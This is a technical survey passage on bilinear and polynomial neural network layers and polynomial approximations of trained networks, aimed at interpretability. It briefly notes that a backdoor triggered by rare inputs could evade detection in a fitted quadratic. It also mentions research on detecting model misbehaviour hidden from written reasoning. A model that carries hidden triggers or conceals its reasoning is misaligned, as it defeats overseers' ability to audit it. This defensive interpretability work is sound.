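| Model | Further training | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
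| Original, fine-tuned | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

The bilinear version beat the untouched original only because it had been trained on the new dataset. It was 0.06 behind the fine-tuned original after nearly five times as much further training. In the later paper, the gap was about 0.05 after training on 400 million tokens. Both gaps were still shrinking when training ended, and 500 million tokens is less than 0.02 per cent of what the original model was trained on.

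The workshop paper concludes that fine-tuning reaches the loss expected of a model that was bilinear from the start. That overstates the result, because the loss of bilinear models trained from scratch was only 0.012 to 0.016 higher than that of SwiGLU models, although on other datasets. Still, a single GPU was enough to convert a model of useful size.

Studying a model converted to bilinear layers doesn't explain the original model. Pearce and colleagues warn that conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and recommend using the bilinear version as well as studying it. The bilinear version's attention layers also still contain a softmax.

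### Attention without softmax

In an attention layer, linear maps turn each token's activation x_i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The dot product q_i · k_j measures how relevant token j is to token i. For each token i, softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the weighted sum of the values v_j. A layer usually has several of these mechanisms, called heads, working in parallel.

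Bilinear attention gives each head a second set of queries and keys, q' and k', and uses the product of the two scores as the weight:

weight of token j for token i = (q_i · k_j)(q'_i · k'_j)

The weights can now be negative and needn't add up to 1. This product contains x_i twice and x_j twice, and the value adds another x_j, so the layer's output is a polynomial of degree 5.

Dropping softmax also allows a cheaper way to compute the output. Let d be the head dimension, which is the length of each query and key. Multiplying out the two dot products gives

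(q · k)(q' · k') = Σ_ab (q_a q'_b)(k_a k'_b)

The product of the two scores, (q·k)(q'·k'), equals one dot product between two longer vectors, Q and K, which hold the d² products q_a q'_b and k_a k'_b respectively. For example, let q = (1, 2), k = (3, 1), q' = (1, 1) and k' = (2, 0). The scores are q·k = 5 and q'·k' = 2, so the weight is 10. The longer vectors are Q = (1, 1, 2, 2) and K = (6, 0, 2, 0), whose dot product is also 10.

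The output for token i can then be regrouped:

Σ_j (Q_i · K_j) v_j = (Σ_j v_j K_j^T) Q_i

The sum in brackets doesn't depend on i, so the model can keep it as a running total, a matrix with d³ entries, and update it once for each new token. For n tokens this takes on the order of n·d³ steps, while comparing every pair of tokens takes n²·d. The running total takes fewer steps once n exceeds d², which is about 16,400 tokens for a head dimension of 128, and roughly 60 times fewer at a million tokens. Softmax attention can't use this shortcut because the exponential of a dot product doesn't split exactly into a finite sum of this kind.

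The same regrouping limits the rank of a head's table of weights. Before the model hides later tokens from earlier ones, the table is the product of an n by d² matrix and a d² by n matrix, so its rank is at most d². With more than d² tokens, at least one K is a combination of the others, and the other tokens' weights determine that token's weight. A softmax table can have full rank at any length. The regrouping starts to save work only past d² tokens, so a head gets the savings only by compressing a long text into a summary of fixed size.

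### Both changes together

In 2026, a researcher compared four language models trained on web text, each with about 500 million parameters. The models covered every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. The model with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4 per cent more data to reach a loss of 3.0. Nearly all of the extra data was due to bilinear attention, since the two kinds of MLP performed about equally well.

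The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which favour the bilinear models. The second set of queries and keys made the models with bilinear attention about 10 per cent larger. Softmax attention also ran much faster because it had specialised code that bilinear attention lacked. The 4 per cent figure doesn't reflect this difference in speed because it is measured in training steps instead of hours.

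However, the researcher used a training recipe that others had tuned for softmax attention, and he blames it for the polynomial versions' much worse results in smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 small. The recipe may have been a poor test of any unfamiliar design. A third type of attention, which other researchers had reported to be more efficient than softmax, did about 100 per cent worse in his set-up, possibly because of a bug or unsuitable settings.

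He estimates that bilinear attention is between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better than softmax attention. A range this wide is reasonable with only one run of each design. The improvement from the smaller size to the larger one might mean that polynomial models catch up as they grow, but the borrowed recipe explains it equally well.

### What is still not a polynomial

Even with both replacements, these models are not fully polynomial, because they still normalise their activations, usually by dividing each activation vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. The four models above also normalised their queries and keys.

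Like the χ-net, other deep polynomial networks need some such control, because each layer squares any difference in scale. Without biases, multiplying the input by a multiplies the output of L bilinear layers by

a^(2^L)

With six layers the exponent is 64. An activation that is 10 per cent too long then makes the output about 450 times too large, and one that is 10 per cent too short makes it about 850 times too small. With twelve layers, the factor for an activation 10 per cent too long has 170 digits, which is far beyond the range of the 16-bit and 32-bit number formats common in neural network training. In a stack of ReLU layers without biases, multiplying the input by a only multiplies the output by a, whatever the depth. Skip connections help polynomial networks by adding terms of lower degree, but the highest-degree terms dominate once activations become large.

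Normalising before each layer removes the problem. Within one bilinear layer this does little harm, since it only rescales all the interactions by the same factor. In a deep model, that factor varies with the layer and the input, so no single polynomial describes the whole computation.

Shallow models can work with less normalisation. Pearce and colleagues removed it from a one-layer language model without affecting the model's loss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tracked a two-layer, attention-only model through training that has only one normalisation step. This step divides by a single number just before the model computes token scores. The model is tiny, with 2.9 million weights, of which 2.1 million convert tokens to activations and back and about 0.8 million are for attention.

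The larger language models normalise throughout, so researchers can analyse their layers exactly but not their complete computation. The networks shown to perform competitively are therefore different from the ones researchers have analysed exactly as a whole.

The final softmax in a language model, which turns token scores into probabilities, is less of an obstacle because an analyst can analyze the scores directly without losing information. The token with the highest score also gets the highest probability, and the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their scores.

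### Why gated layers may improve faster with size

Shazeer had no explanation for the success of gated layers and jokingly credited "divine benevolence". Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, proposes an explanation based on how well layers approximate curves. If a layer with n neurons approximates a smooth function of one variable, and each neuron's ReLU switches on at a different point, these points divide the line into about n pieces of width 1/n. On each piece, an ordinary ReLU layer outputs a straight line, while a layer with a ReLU gate outputs a parabola because it multiplies two linear functions.

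An ordinary layer approximates a curve with straight segments, which can match its height and slope but not its bend, so the error shrinks with the square of the segment width. A gated layer uses pieces of parabolas, which can also match the bend, so the error shrinks with the cube. Doubling the neurons halves the width of each piece, which divides the error by four in an ordinary layer and by eight in a gated one.

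Queiruga constructed weights that achieve these rates, then trained networks with up to 50 neurons. The measured exponents were −2.13 and −3.08, close to the predicted −2 and −3. The gated layer needed about 15 neurons, and half as many parameters, to match the accuracy of the ordinary layer with 50 neurons. It also improved faster in five of six further tests with two to eight inputs. On California house prices, the most complex of the real datasets, both exponents were −0.09. Queiruga cautions that the effect may not dominate in large models, where the functions they must learn may not be smooth enough.

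This result doesn't hold for bilinear layers, which have no switching points. With one input, every neuron computes a parabola, and a sum of parabolas is another parabola, so a bilinear layer with a million neurons fits a curve no better than one with a few. With more inputs, a layer can use many more neurons before extra ones stop helping, since a quadratic function of 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million coefficients. But a layer of any width is still quadratic, and only adding more layers can raise the degree.

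If these rates held in language models, the advantage of gated layers over bilinear ones should grow with model size. There is little evidence of this so far. Pearce and colleagues say their results held at every size they tried, and the two kinds of MLP were still about equal at 500 million parameters. Both tests used models much smaller than deployed ones.

### Would developers switch?

Gated layers with a nonlinear function are now the norm in large language models. Queiruga names Gemma and Qwen as examples, and Pearce and colleagues list LLaMA, Mistral and PaLM. This partly favours bilinear MLPs, because these models already multiply two linear maps and the only change needed is removing the nonlinear function. But the largest bilinear model in any of these experiments is the converted TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. According to Tarasov and colleagues, production models such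 as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi have tens to hundreds of billions.

To get a model that people can analyse, a developer would have to accept a loss of a few per cent on every training run, rewrite fast code and retune the training recipe. Queiruga's proposal for improving on gated layers keeps the nonlinear gate and multiplies by a third linear map, so research aimed at performance alone could add more multiplication to models without making them polynomial.

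Advocates of polynomial models argue that these models could be worth building even if they don't match the best general models. Mistakes do little harm when a model proposes mathematical proofs and a program checks them. A self-driving car needs to be far more reliable, and its makers might accept a weaker, specialised model if they could verify what it does. If such models earned enough money, they could even draw investment away from unreliable general systems. Pearce and colleagues suggest a technical basis for such verification, since one could plausibly prove a limit on how far a bilinear layer's output can differ from a simplified account of it.

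This argument depends on polynomial models being more reliable in practice, which nobody has yet shown. The negation circuit, the most detailed account of a computation in a bilinear language model, explained less than half of the variation in a single latent. A proof about one layer is also far from a guarantee about a car. The argument would be stronger if analysis of even one specialised polynomial model had caught a dangerous error that ordinary testing missed.

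The change of architecture may also be unnecessary. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons in ordinary networks are understandable as they are. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles", his unit of counting, have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the work an important update but rejected the idea that interpretability is close to solved.

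If Cammarata is right, one reason for switching to polynomial layers is weaker. But the main attraction of bilinear layers is that they give an exact formula for how a layer combines its inputs, which knowing what a neuron responds to does not provide. His essay also offers some support for changing architectures. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an old image model were interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data. Engineers had made those improvements to help deep layers learn, and the clearer neurons were a side effect.

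Two of the groups best placed to promote a more interpretable architecture have changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can measure. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but it now gives more weight to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning and finding the causes of incidents.

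These reasons concern urgency and don't count against the mathematics of polynomial layers, but they make it harder to persuade people to adopt a new architecture. An investigator who wants to know why a deployed model attacked a real computer system has to examine that model, because a bilinear version trained afterwards might have behaved differently.

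## Replacing a trained ReLU network with a polynomial approximation

Researchers who need to explain a network already in use can leave it unchanged and study a polynomial that approximates it. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas that give the best such polynomial directly from the weights of an MLP or gated linear unit with one hidden layer. A quadratic approximation has interaction matrices, and researchers can interpret their eigenvectors as they would those of a bilinear layer.

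No polynomial matches ReLU everywhere, so the best polynomial depends on the inputs. Belrose and Rigg minimise the average squared error over inputs from a Gaussian distribution with a chosen mean and covariance. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with that mean and covariance, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two. They chose the Gaussian because they wanted features of the model rather than of a dataset, and they find it unclear which of these sparse autoencoders capture. The mean and covariance usually still come from data, though.

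### The best linear approximation

Let f(x) be one output of the network, μ the mean input, and E[·] an average over inputs. Ordinary least squares gives the best approximation of the form α + β · x:

β = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)), α = E[f(x)] − β · μ

One could estimate these averages by running the network on many inputs. With Gaussian inputs, one can calculate them instead:

1. Before the ReLU, a neuron computes y = w · x + b. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so y has a Gaussian distribution. Its mean m and standard deviation s follow from the weights.
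2. The neuron's average output is m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s). Here φ is the standard Gaussian density, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t.
3. Stein's lemma gives the covariance between the neuron's output and each input. For any reasonably smooth function g, and y and x_j jointly Gaussian, Cov(g(y), x_j) = Cov(y, x_j) E[g′(y)].
4. The network's output is a weighted sum of its neurons plus a constant, so its mean and covariances are weighted sums of theirs, with the constant added to the mean.

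For a single standard Gaussian variable, the lemma says that E[x g(x)] = E[g′(x)]. This follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x). (The paper writes the general version with E[g(y) x_j] on the left, which is correct only if x_j has mean zero.)

The slope of ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so E[g′(y)] is the probability p that the neuron is on. The covariance matrix of the inputs then cancels. If v_a is the weight from neuron a to the output, what remains is

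β = Σ_a v_a p_a w_a

The best linear approximation keeps the network's weights and replaces each neuron's on/off switch with the fraction of inputs that turn the neuron on.

### One ReLU neuron worked out

Take a single neuron, ReLU(x), with a standard Gaussian input. Its average output is φ(0) = 0.399, and it is on half the time, so the best line is

0.399 + 0.5x

The average of x² is 1, and half of it comes from positive x, so ReLU(x)² averages 0.5. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.399², leaves a variance of 0.341. The line's variance is 0.5² = 0.25, about 73 per cent of the total.

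To get the best quadratic, add a multiple of x² − 1. This function averages zero and is uncorrelated with x, so the line stays as it was. The least-squares coefficient is E[ReLU(x)(x² − 1)] / E[(x² − 1)²] = 0.399/2, which gives

0.199 + 0.5x + 0.199x²

The new term explains a further 0.080 of the variance and brings the total to about 97 per cent.

| x | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
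| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Best line | −1.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 5.40 |
| Best quadratic | 0.49 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 3.49 | 25.15 |

The quadratic is close where most inputs lie and wildly wrong at 10, which a standard Gaussian variable practically never reaches.

A cubic is no better than a quadratic, because the linear term already reproduces the linear half of ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|), and only even powers help approximate |x|. A degree-4 polynomial explains 98.6 per cent of the variance, as calculated from the full series in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024). Beyond that, the approximation improves more slowly because ReLU has a kink at zero. According to *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020), reaching a typical error of δ requires a degree of order δ^(−4/3), so halving the error takes about 2.5 times the degree.

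### Adding squares and products

With many inputs, a quadratic also includes the products x_j x_k. Least squares can treat each product as an extra input, but it then requires averages of the form E[g(y) x_j x_k], which involve three Gaussian variables at once. Belrose and Rigg reduce these to averages over y alone by splitting each input into a part that follows y and a remainder:

x_j = c_j + d_j y + e_j

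Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, the remainder e_j is independent of y, and multiplying out gives

E[g(y) x_j x_k] = d_j d_k E[g(y) y²] + (c_j d_k + c_k d_j) E[g(y) y] + (c_j c_k + Cov(e_j, e_k)) E[g(y)]

The paper prints the last bracket as a product, c_j c_k Cov(e_j, e_k). This must be a misprint, because the paper's general formula gives the sum, c_j c_k + Cov(e_j, e_k). The product also fails when g is 1 everywhere and x_j and x_k are the same standard Gaussian variable, independent of y. The left side is then the average of x_j², which is 1. On the right, every c and d is zero and the covariance is 1, so the sum gives 1 and the product gives 0.

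The remaining averages have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU and can be computed by numerical integration for other activation functions. Gated linear units need this formula even for a linear approximation, because each of their neurons already multiplies two weighted sums. Belrose and Rigg derived the gated case but tested only a ReLU network.

For a single Gaussian and ReLU neurons, applying Stein's lemma twice gives the interaction matrix directly:

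Q = ½ Σ_a v_a h_a w_a w_a^T, with h_a = φ(m_a/s_a)/s_a

h_a is the density of y at zero, which measures how often inputs fall near the point where the neuron switches on or off. The best quadratic approximation replaces each ReLU neuron with a squaring neuron that has the same incoming weights, plus a linear part. A neuron that is almost always on or off contributes almost nothing to Q.

### Experiments on MNIST

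Belrose and Rigg trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons on MNIST and fitted polynomials to it at many points during training. They modelled the images as a mixture of ten Gaussians, each with the mean and covariance of one digit's images. Earlier work had found that people can hardly distinguish real digits from samples of such a mixture.

The linear formulas extend easily to a mixture, but the quadratic ones proved intractable. MNIST's 784 pixels have 307,720 squares and products, and the covariance matrix of these has about 95 billion entries, too many for the memory of a single high-end graphics card. The team therefore calculated the quadratic for standard Gaussian inputs, for which this matrix is diagonal, and then fine-tuned it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. The main results use this fine-tuned quadratic, which should be close to the best one because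 the problem has no false minima.

The linear fit began to worsen sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept worsening until about step 4,000. The quadratic fit hardly changed over this period. At the end of training, quadratics still explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. The team measured this on samples from the mixture, not on real digits.

Part of that high figure comes from ReLU itself. For a single ReLU neuron with no bias and standard Gaussian inputs, the best quadratic explains about 97 per cent of the variance. The same is true of a layer of such neurons, whatever it computes, if their weights are perpendicular. The quadratic can explain much less if the weights overlap so that the neurons' linear and quadratic parts cancel. The change during training is more informative, because the linear fit got worse while the architecture stayed the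 same.

A further experiment tested whether the fitted polynomial is informative about the network's behaviour on real images. Belrose and Rigg applied a singular value decomposition to the linear fit's 784 by 10 coefficient matrix to find its most important directions in pixel space, then removed these from the test images. The original network's accuracy fell in step with that of the approximations. It was below 50 per cent after four directions were removed and close to chance after ten, although people could still recognise the digits.

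This is good evidence that the network relies on those ten directions. It is weaker evidence that the fit captures something specific to this network. MNIST digits differ in simple ways, so directions computed from the images alone might cause errors in any digit classifier. The team did not compare those directions with the ones from the fit. The experiment also did not test the quadratic terms, because all the directions came from the linear fit.

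### Do networks learn polynomials of increasing degree?

Belrose and Rigg predicted that the linear fit would get worse first and the quadratic fit later, as the network shifted to higher-degree functions. Their results clearly support a shift from linear to quadratic functions, but do not show a later shift to cubic or higher-degree functions, possibly because MNIST is too easy to require one.

The prediction was also wrong about the start of training. Both fits improved over the first few hundred steps, so the network was becoming simpler. Belrose and Rigg suggest that training first removes noise left by random initialization. The effect disappeared when they compared predicted probabilities instead of raw outputs, so it may have little to do with classification.

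In the fits for the digit 3, the linear coefficients came to resemble a 3 before the top eigenvector of the quadratic did. Both images were clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, then deteriorated as the network began to overfit.

Other researchers have found a similar order by changing the data. An image can be written as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) tested image classifiers on pictures whose phases had been exchanged between classes. The exchange hurt performance more as training went on, which indicates that the networks learned to use amplitudes, which depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, before phases, which carry more complex structure.

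*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses the degree of a fitted polynomial as a practical measure of a network's complexity. Its "effective degree" tracked generalisation throughout training and predicted it better than sharpness, a widely used measure of how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. Penalising a high effective degree during training improved generalisation on images, text and reinforcement learning. The polynomial has to measure complexity reliably for this purpose, but it doesn't need to be readable.

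### What a good average fit can miss

A least-squares fit gives rare inputs little weight, however important they are. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 3) on a standard Gaussian input is active for about one input in 740. The best quadratic approximation explains only about 6 per cent of its variance, compared with 97 per cent for ReLU(x). *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) proves more generally that the share of variance that polynomials of any fixed degree can capture falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

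This does not show up in the overall score. If a network computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 3), the best quadratic explains 96.6 per cent of the variance, almost the same as without the second neuron. Yet when x₂ = 5, that neuron adds 2 to the network's output and only 0.06 to the quadratic's. A backdoor that responds to an unusual trigger could work the same way. Someone who looked for it in the eigenvectors of a fitted quadratic could easily miss it, even with an excellent fit.

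Increasing the degree is rarely practical because the exact method for degree n stores on the order of d·k^n numbers for a layer with k inputs and d neurons. Each extra degree therefore multiplies the storage by k. Belrose and Rigg conclude that degree 2 is the practical maximum for large layers, and that their approach alone is of little use for a network that quadratics fit poorly.

Weight-based methods can do better on rare events if they don't have to produce a single readable polynomial. The layer-by-layer method of Wu and colleagues also approximates activation functions with polynomials that are optimal for Gaussian inputs. They used it to estimate how often a neuron's input exceeds a high threshold in random ReLU networks. For probabilities around two in a million, their typical error stayed below 30 per cent with about as much computation as 5,695 test runs. Sampling with that many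 runs would almost always give an estimate of zero.

### Taylor expansions of deep networks

*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) converts networks with several hidden layers into polynomials. It replaces each activation function with its Taylor series around zero, which matches the function's value and derivatives at that point, and then substitutes each layer's polynomials into the next. The method requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU.

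A Taylor series is accurate only near its centre. For tanh around 0, the first two nonzero terms are x − x³/3. At x = 0.5 they give 0.458, close to the true value of 0.462, but at x = 3 they give −6 when the true value is 0.995. Morala and colleagues therefore scale all inputs to between −1 and 1, and during training they force the absolute values of each hidden neuron's incoming weights to add to 1. Because tanh outputs also lie between −1 and 1, the weighted sum entering each hidden neuron stays in that range.

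Morala and colleagues tested the constraint on data generated from 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ plus noise. The polynomial closely matched a network trained under the constraint, and the polynomial's two largest coefficients were those of x₁ and x₂x₃. It did not match an otherwise identical network trained without the constraint. In practice, the network has to be trained with the conversion in mind, although they present their method as suitable for existing networks. The constraint also slows the network's learning.

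The degree is a problem here too. Keeping three terms' worth of powers at each of four hidden layers produces a polynomial of degree 3⁴ = 81, so the team discards every term above a chosen maximum. They tried this on a network with three hidden layers that predicts one of seven forest types from 54 measurements of a plot of land, and counted how often the polynomial and the network chose the same type:

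| Maximum degree | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms for each forest type | 55 | 1,540 | 29,260 |
| Agreement with the network | 99.3% | 99.3% | 95.3% |

A linear function therefore reproduces almost all of this network's decisions. The constraint may be partly responsible, because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs. The drop at degree 3 could not happen with least squares, because adding a term never worsens the average fit on the distribution used for fitting. Taylor coefficients don't guarantee this, and the team attributes the drop to errors that grow faster at higher degrees outside the range where the approximation is accurate.

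The coefficients did expose a mistake. For aspen forest, which grows at high elevations, the coefficient for elevation was negative. The network had failed to learn this forest type and never predicted it. A table of its predictions would also have revealed the failure, but not the mistaken role of elevation.

### Polynomial fits to transformer layers

Transformer MLPs are a harder test because their inputs come from other layers and look much less Gaussian than digits do. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted the best linear map to all 12 MLPs in each of three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, using activations from about 15,000 tokens per layer. The maps explained between 22 and 99.6 per cent of the variance, with both extremes in GPT-2. Pythia has the same size and activation function as GPT-2 but a very different pattern across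 its layers, so the differences come from training, not the architecture.

Whipp then added a bilinear term of rank 16 to each linear map. In half of the 36 layers, the term explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance, and the largest gain in any layer was 13 points. The layers where the linear map had left the most variance unexplained did not gain more than the others.

This result is discouraging for quadratic approximations, but rank 16 is a severe restriction. The rank-16 term has about 38,000 parameters, while a full quadratic map with GPT-2's 768 inputs and outputs has about 227 million coefficients. Belrose and Rigg's approximation includes a separate square for each of a layer's 3,072 neurons. The result shows that no small set of products accounts for most of what the linear map misses. A quadratic with many products could still be a good approximation, but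 it would be harder to read.

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, tested polynomials of degree 2 to 7 on GPT-2. He reduced the inputs to their 50 main directions and fitted the polynomials to the error left by a linear fit, using the tokens where that error was largest. The polynomials explained at most 6 per cent of this error in layer 9 and 26 per cent in layer 11. Fitting separate polynomials to groups of similar tokens did not help. Balogh argues that the layers work more like switches than smooth curves. In layer 11, one neuron is on for 95 per cent of tokens when seven specific others are all off, and for 0.5 per cent when all seven are on.

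If he is right, polynomials describe these layers poorly, as they did the neuron with a high threshold. However, in layer 9 the higher-degree polynomials did worse on new text than the lower-degree ones, which is a sign of overfitting. Computing the coefficients from the weights would avoid overfitting, but neither he nor Whipp tried it. Belrose and Rigg suggest this as future work, but it would require treating the activations as Gaussian. That assumption is doubtful in GPT-2, where a few directions have far more variance than the rest.

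Explained variance is also an unreliable guide to how well a language model will perform with the approximation in place. In the first layer of llama-160m, the linear map explained 96 per cent of the variance, but when Whipp replaced the MLP with it, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its log loss) rose by 76 from about 41. Adding the bilinear term reduced the increase to 43, although the term explained only another 0.2 percentage points of the variance. A few high-variance directions can dominate explained variance even when later layers depend on low-variance ones.

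In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), Balogh replaced one MLP at a time with a linear map in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Large, each replacement raised perplexity by between 0.38 and 3.7 per cent. In the largest model, Pythia-2.8B, the increase was less than 4 per cent for most middle layers but 513 per cent for the first layer. A substitute therefore has to be tested inside the model, however well or badly it approximates the original MLP.

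TinyLlama illustrates the difference between fitting a trained network and retraining it. Pearce and colleagues converted the model to bilinear layers with a modest loss of performance. Their layers had full width, and further training let the whole model adapt to them. Whipp instead fitted two of the original model's MLPs. Linear maps explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variance, and his low-rank bilinear term added at most 0.1 percentage points. Quadratic layers can evidently replace TinyLlama's MLPs, but this doesn't mean that the original MLPs compute anything close to a quadratic.

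## Autoencoders that describe activations with quadratic functions

Polynomials can also describe the activations that pass between a network's layers, whatever functions the layers compute. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe activations with single directions, which are a poor fit for concepts whose values lie on a circle or a curved surface. Bilinear autoencoders, developed by the χ-net researchers to address this, have latents that are quadratic functions of the activation.

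### Why a circle is awkward for a sparse autoencoder

When the activations for one concept lie on a curved shape, researchers call that shape a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for manifolds in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They put different values of one concept into a fixed sentence and projected the activations from layer 19 onto their main directions of variation. Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix and colours a bowl-shaped surface, while ages and temperatures lay along lines.

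There is a theoretical reason to expect such shapes. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), Modell and colleagues showed that if a concept and its representation correspond continuously and one to one, the representation is a manifold with the same topology as the concept. The representation of a repeating cycle, such as the week, would then have to be a closed loop.

An SAE can represent a circle in two main ways. It can rebuild every point by combining a few directions that span the circle's plane. This takes at least three directions, because SAE latents can't be negative, and two of them are active at most points. Alternatively, the SAE can give each stretch of the circle its own direction and activate only one at a time. With seven evenly spaced directions, a point halfway between two of them is about 26 degrees from each, and rebuilding it from one latent loses 19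 per cent of its squared length. If training penalises active latents, this second solution can still have the lower total loss.

Bhalla and colleagues call the compact solution capture and the piecemeal one shattering. In a third outcome, dilution, many partly redundant latents are active and no small group accounts for the whole shape. To see when each occurs, they mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, into artificial activations. Capture worked best when the SAE kept about four latents active. The shapes shattered with fewer active latents and were diluted with many more.

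The SAEs that the team trained on Llama gave diluted representations. When the team added latents one by one for each manifold, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On the helix of years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

Each of these latents shows only a fragment of the concept. Bhalla and colleagues regrouped the fragments by modelling which latents tend to activate together and which exclude each other. Comparing the latents' directions didn't work, because latents for neighbouring parts of a manifold can point in quite different directions. Their method recovered the manifolds for temperature and colour and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific text. They regard this regrouping as a workaround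 and call for autoencoders that treat shapes as basic units.

### Rebuilding products instead of coordinates

Dooms and Gauderis (2025) had already proposed an autoencoder of this kind in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*. It rebuilds the matrix X = xx^T, whose entry in row a and column b is the product x_a x_b, instead of the activation x. Each latent has a symmetric matrix W_i and takes the value

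z_i = x^T W_i x

This is the formula for one output of a bilinear layer, with W_i as its interaction matrix. It is quadratic in x but linear in the entries of X. The decoder uses the same matrices to rebuild X:

X̂ = Σ_i z_i W_i

(PolySAE, a different design, keeps linear latents and adds products of them to the decoder.)

In the small language model Qwen 3.5 (0.8B), an activation has 1,024 coordinates, so X has about 525,000 distinct entries. The autoencoder has only 8,192 latents, so it can keep only some combinations of products. By contrast, an SAE with 8,192 latents has eight for every coordinate, so without a sparsity constraint it could copy its input.

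Training requires the squared error between X̂ and X, but writing out X̂ for a batch of 8,192 tokens would take about 8.6 billion numbers. Dooms and Gauderis avoid this with a kernel trick, which means computing inner products in a large space without constructing the vectors in it. Multiplying out the squared error gives

‖X̂ − X‖² = Σ_ij K_ij z_i z_j − 2 Σ_i z_i² + ‖x‖⁴

K_ij is the sum of the products of matching entries of W_i and W_j. If the two matrices are w_i w_i^T and w_j w_j^T, K_ij is (w_i · w_j)². The formula depends only on the latents, the weights and the length of x.

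For example, let x = (1, 2), and let the two latents compute x₁² and x₂². Their values are 1 and 4, and K is the identity matrix, so the error is 17 − 34 + 25 = 8. Calculating the error directly gives the same answer. X has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and 2 in its other two entries. The reconstruction matches the diagonal but has 0 in place of each 2, so the error is 2² + 2² = 8.

### A sparsity penalty that ignores scale

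Many SAEs penalise the absolute values of their latents, which the model can reduce by shrinking every latent without making any of them more selective. Bilinear autoencoders use a measure called Hoyer density instead. Let z be the list of one latent's values on the n tokens in a batch, and let b be an offset that the latent learns (an addition in the 2026 version):

density = (‖z − b‖₁ / ‖z − b‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

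Here ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖ ‖₂ is the ordinary length. The density is 0 if only one token's value differs from b, and 1 if all of them differ by the same amount. With 100 tokens and b = 0, a latent that is equally active on four tokens and zero on the rest has a density of 0.11, and doubling all its values does not change the density.

On an earlier model, Qwen3-0.6B, Dooms and Gauderis reduced the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without loss in reconstruction. The product of two independent Gaussian variables has a density of about 0.64, so 0.6 is close to what unselective latents would have. The drop to 0.2 therefore reflects selectivity learned in training.

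Even when density is low, many latents have small nonzero values. When Dooms and Gauderis kept only the largest latents and set the rest to zero, they needed more than 500 active latents to match the reconstruction of their other versions. SAEs often use between 30 and a few hundred. An analyst can ignore the small values when naming a latent, but together they contribute to the reconstruction.

### Atomic, composite and quadratic latents

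In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) set out three hypotheses about how concepts combine to form an activation. All three say that X is a weighted sum of a few matrices W_i, and they differ in which matrices they allow:

- Under the atomic hypothesis, each W_i is a single term w_i w_i^T, so the latent computes one square, (w_i · x)².
- Under the composite hypothesis, each W_i is a weighted sum of a few such terms from a shared collection.
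- Under the quadratic hypothesis, W_i can be any symmetric matrix.

The team adopts these as working assumptions, much as SAE researchers assume that concepts are directions. In the composite autoencoder, 8,192 latents share 16,384 basic terms. The team keeps 0.1 per cent of the possible connections between them, so each latent uses 16 terms on average, though training can distribute them unevenly. In the trained models, each basic term is a product of two weighted sums, so it can have rank two.

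In three dimensions, the linear latents x₁ and x₂ each divide the space with a plane, and their sum x₁ + x₂ also divides it with a plane, at a different angle. Combining their squares can produce curved surfaces. The sum x₁² + x₂² equals 1 on a cylinder around the third axis, with circular cross-sections. The difference x₁² − x₂² equals 1 on a surface whose cross-sections perpendicular to that axis are hyperbolas.

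| Activation | x₁ + x₂ | x₁² + x₂² | x₁² − x₂² |
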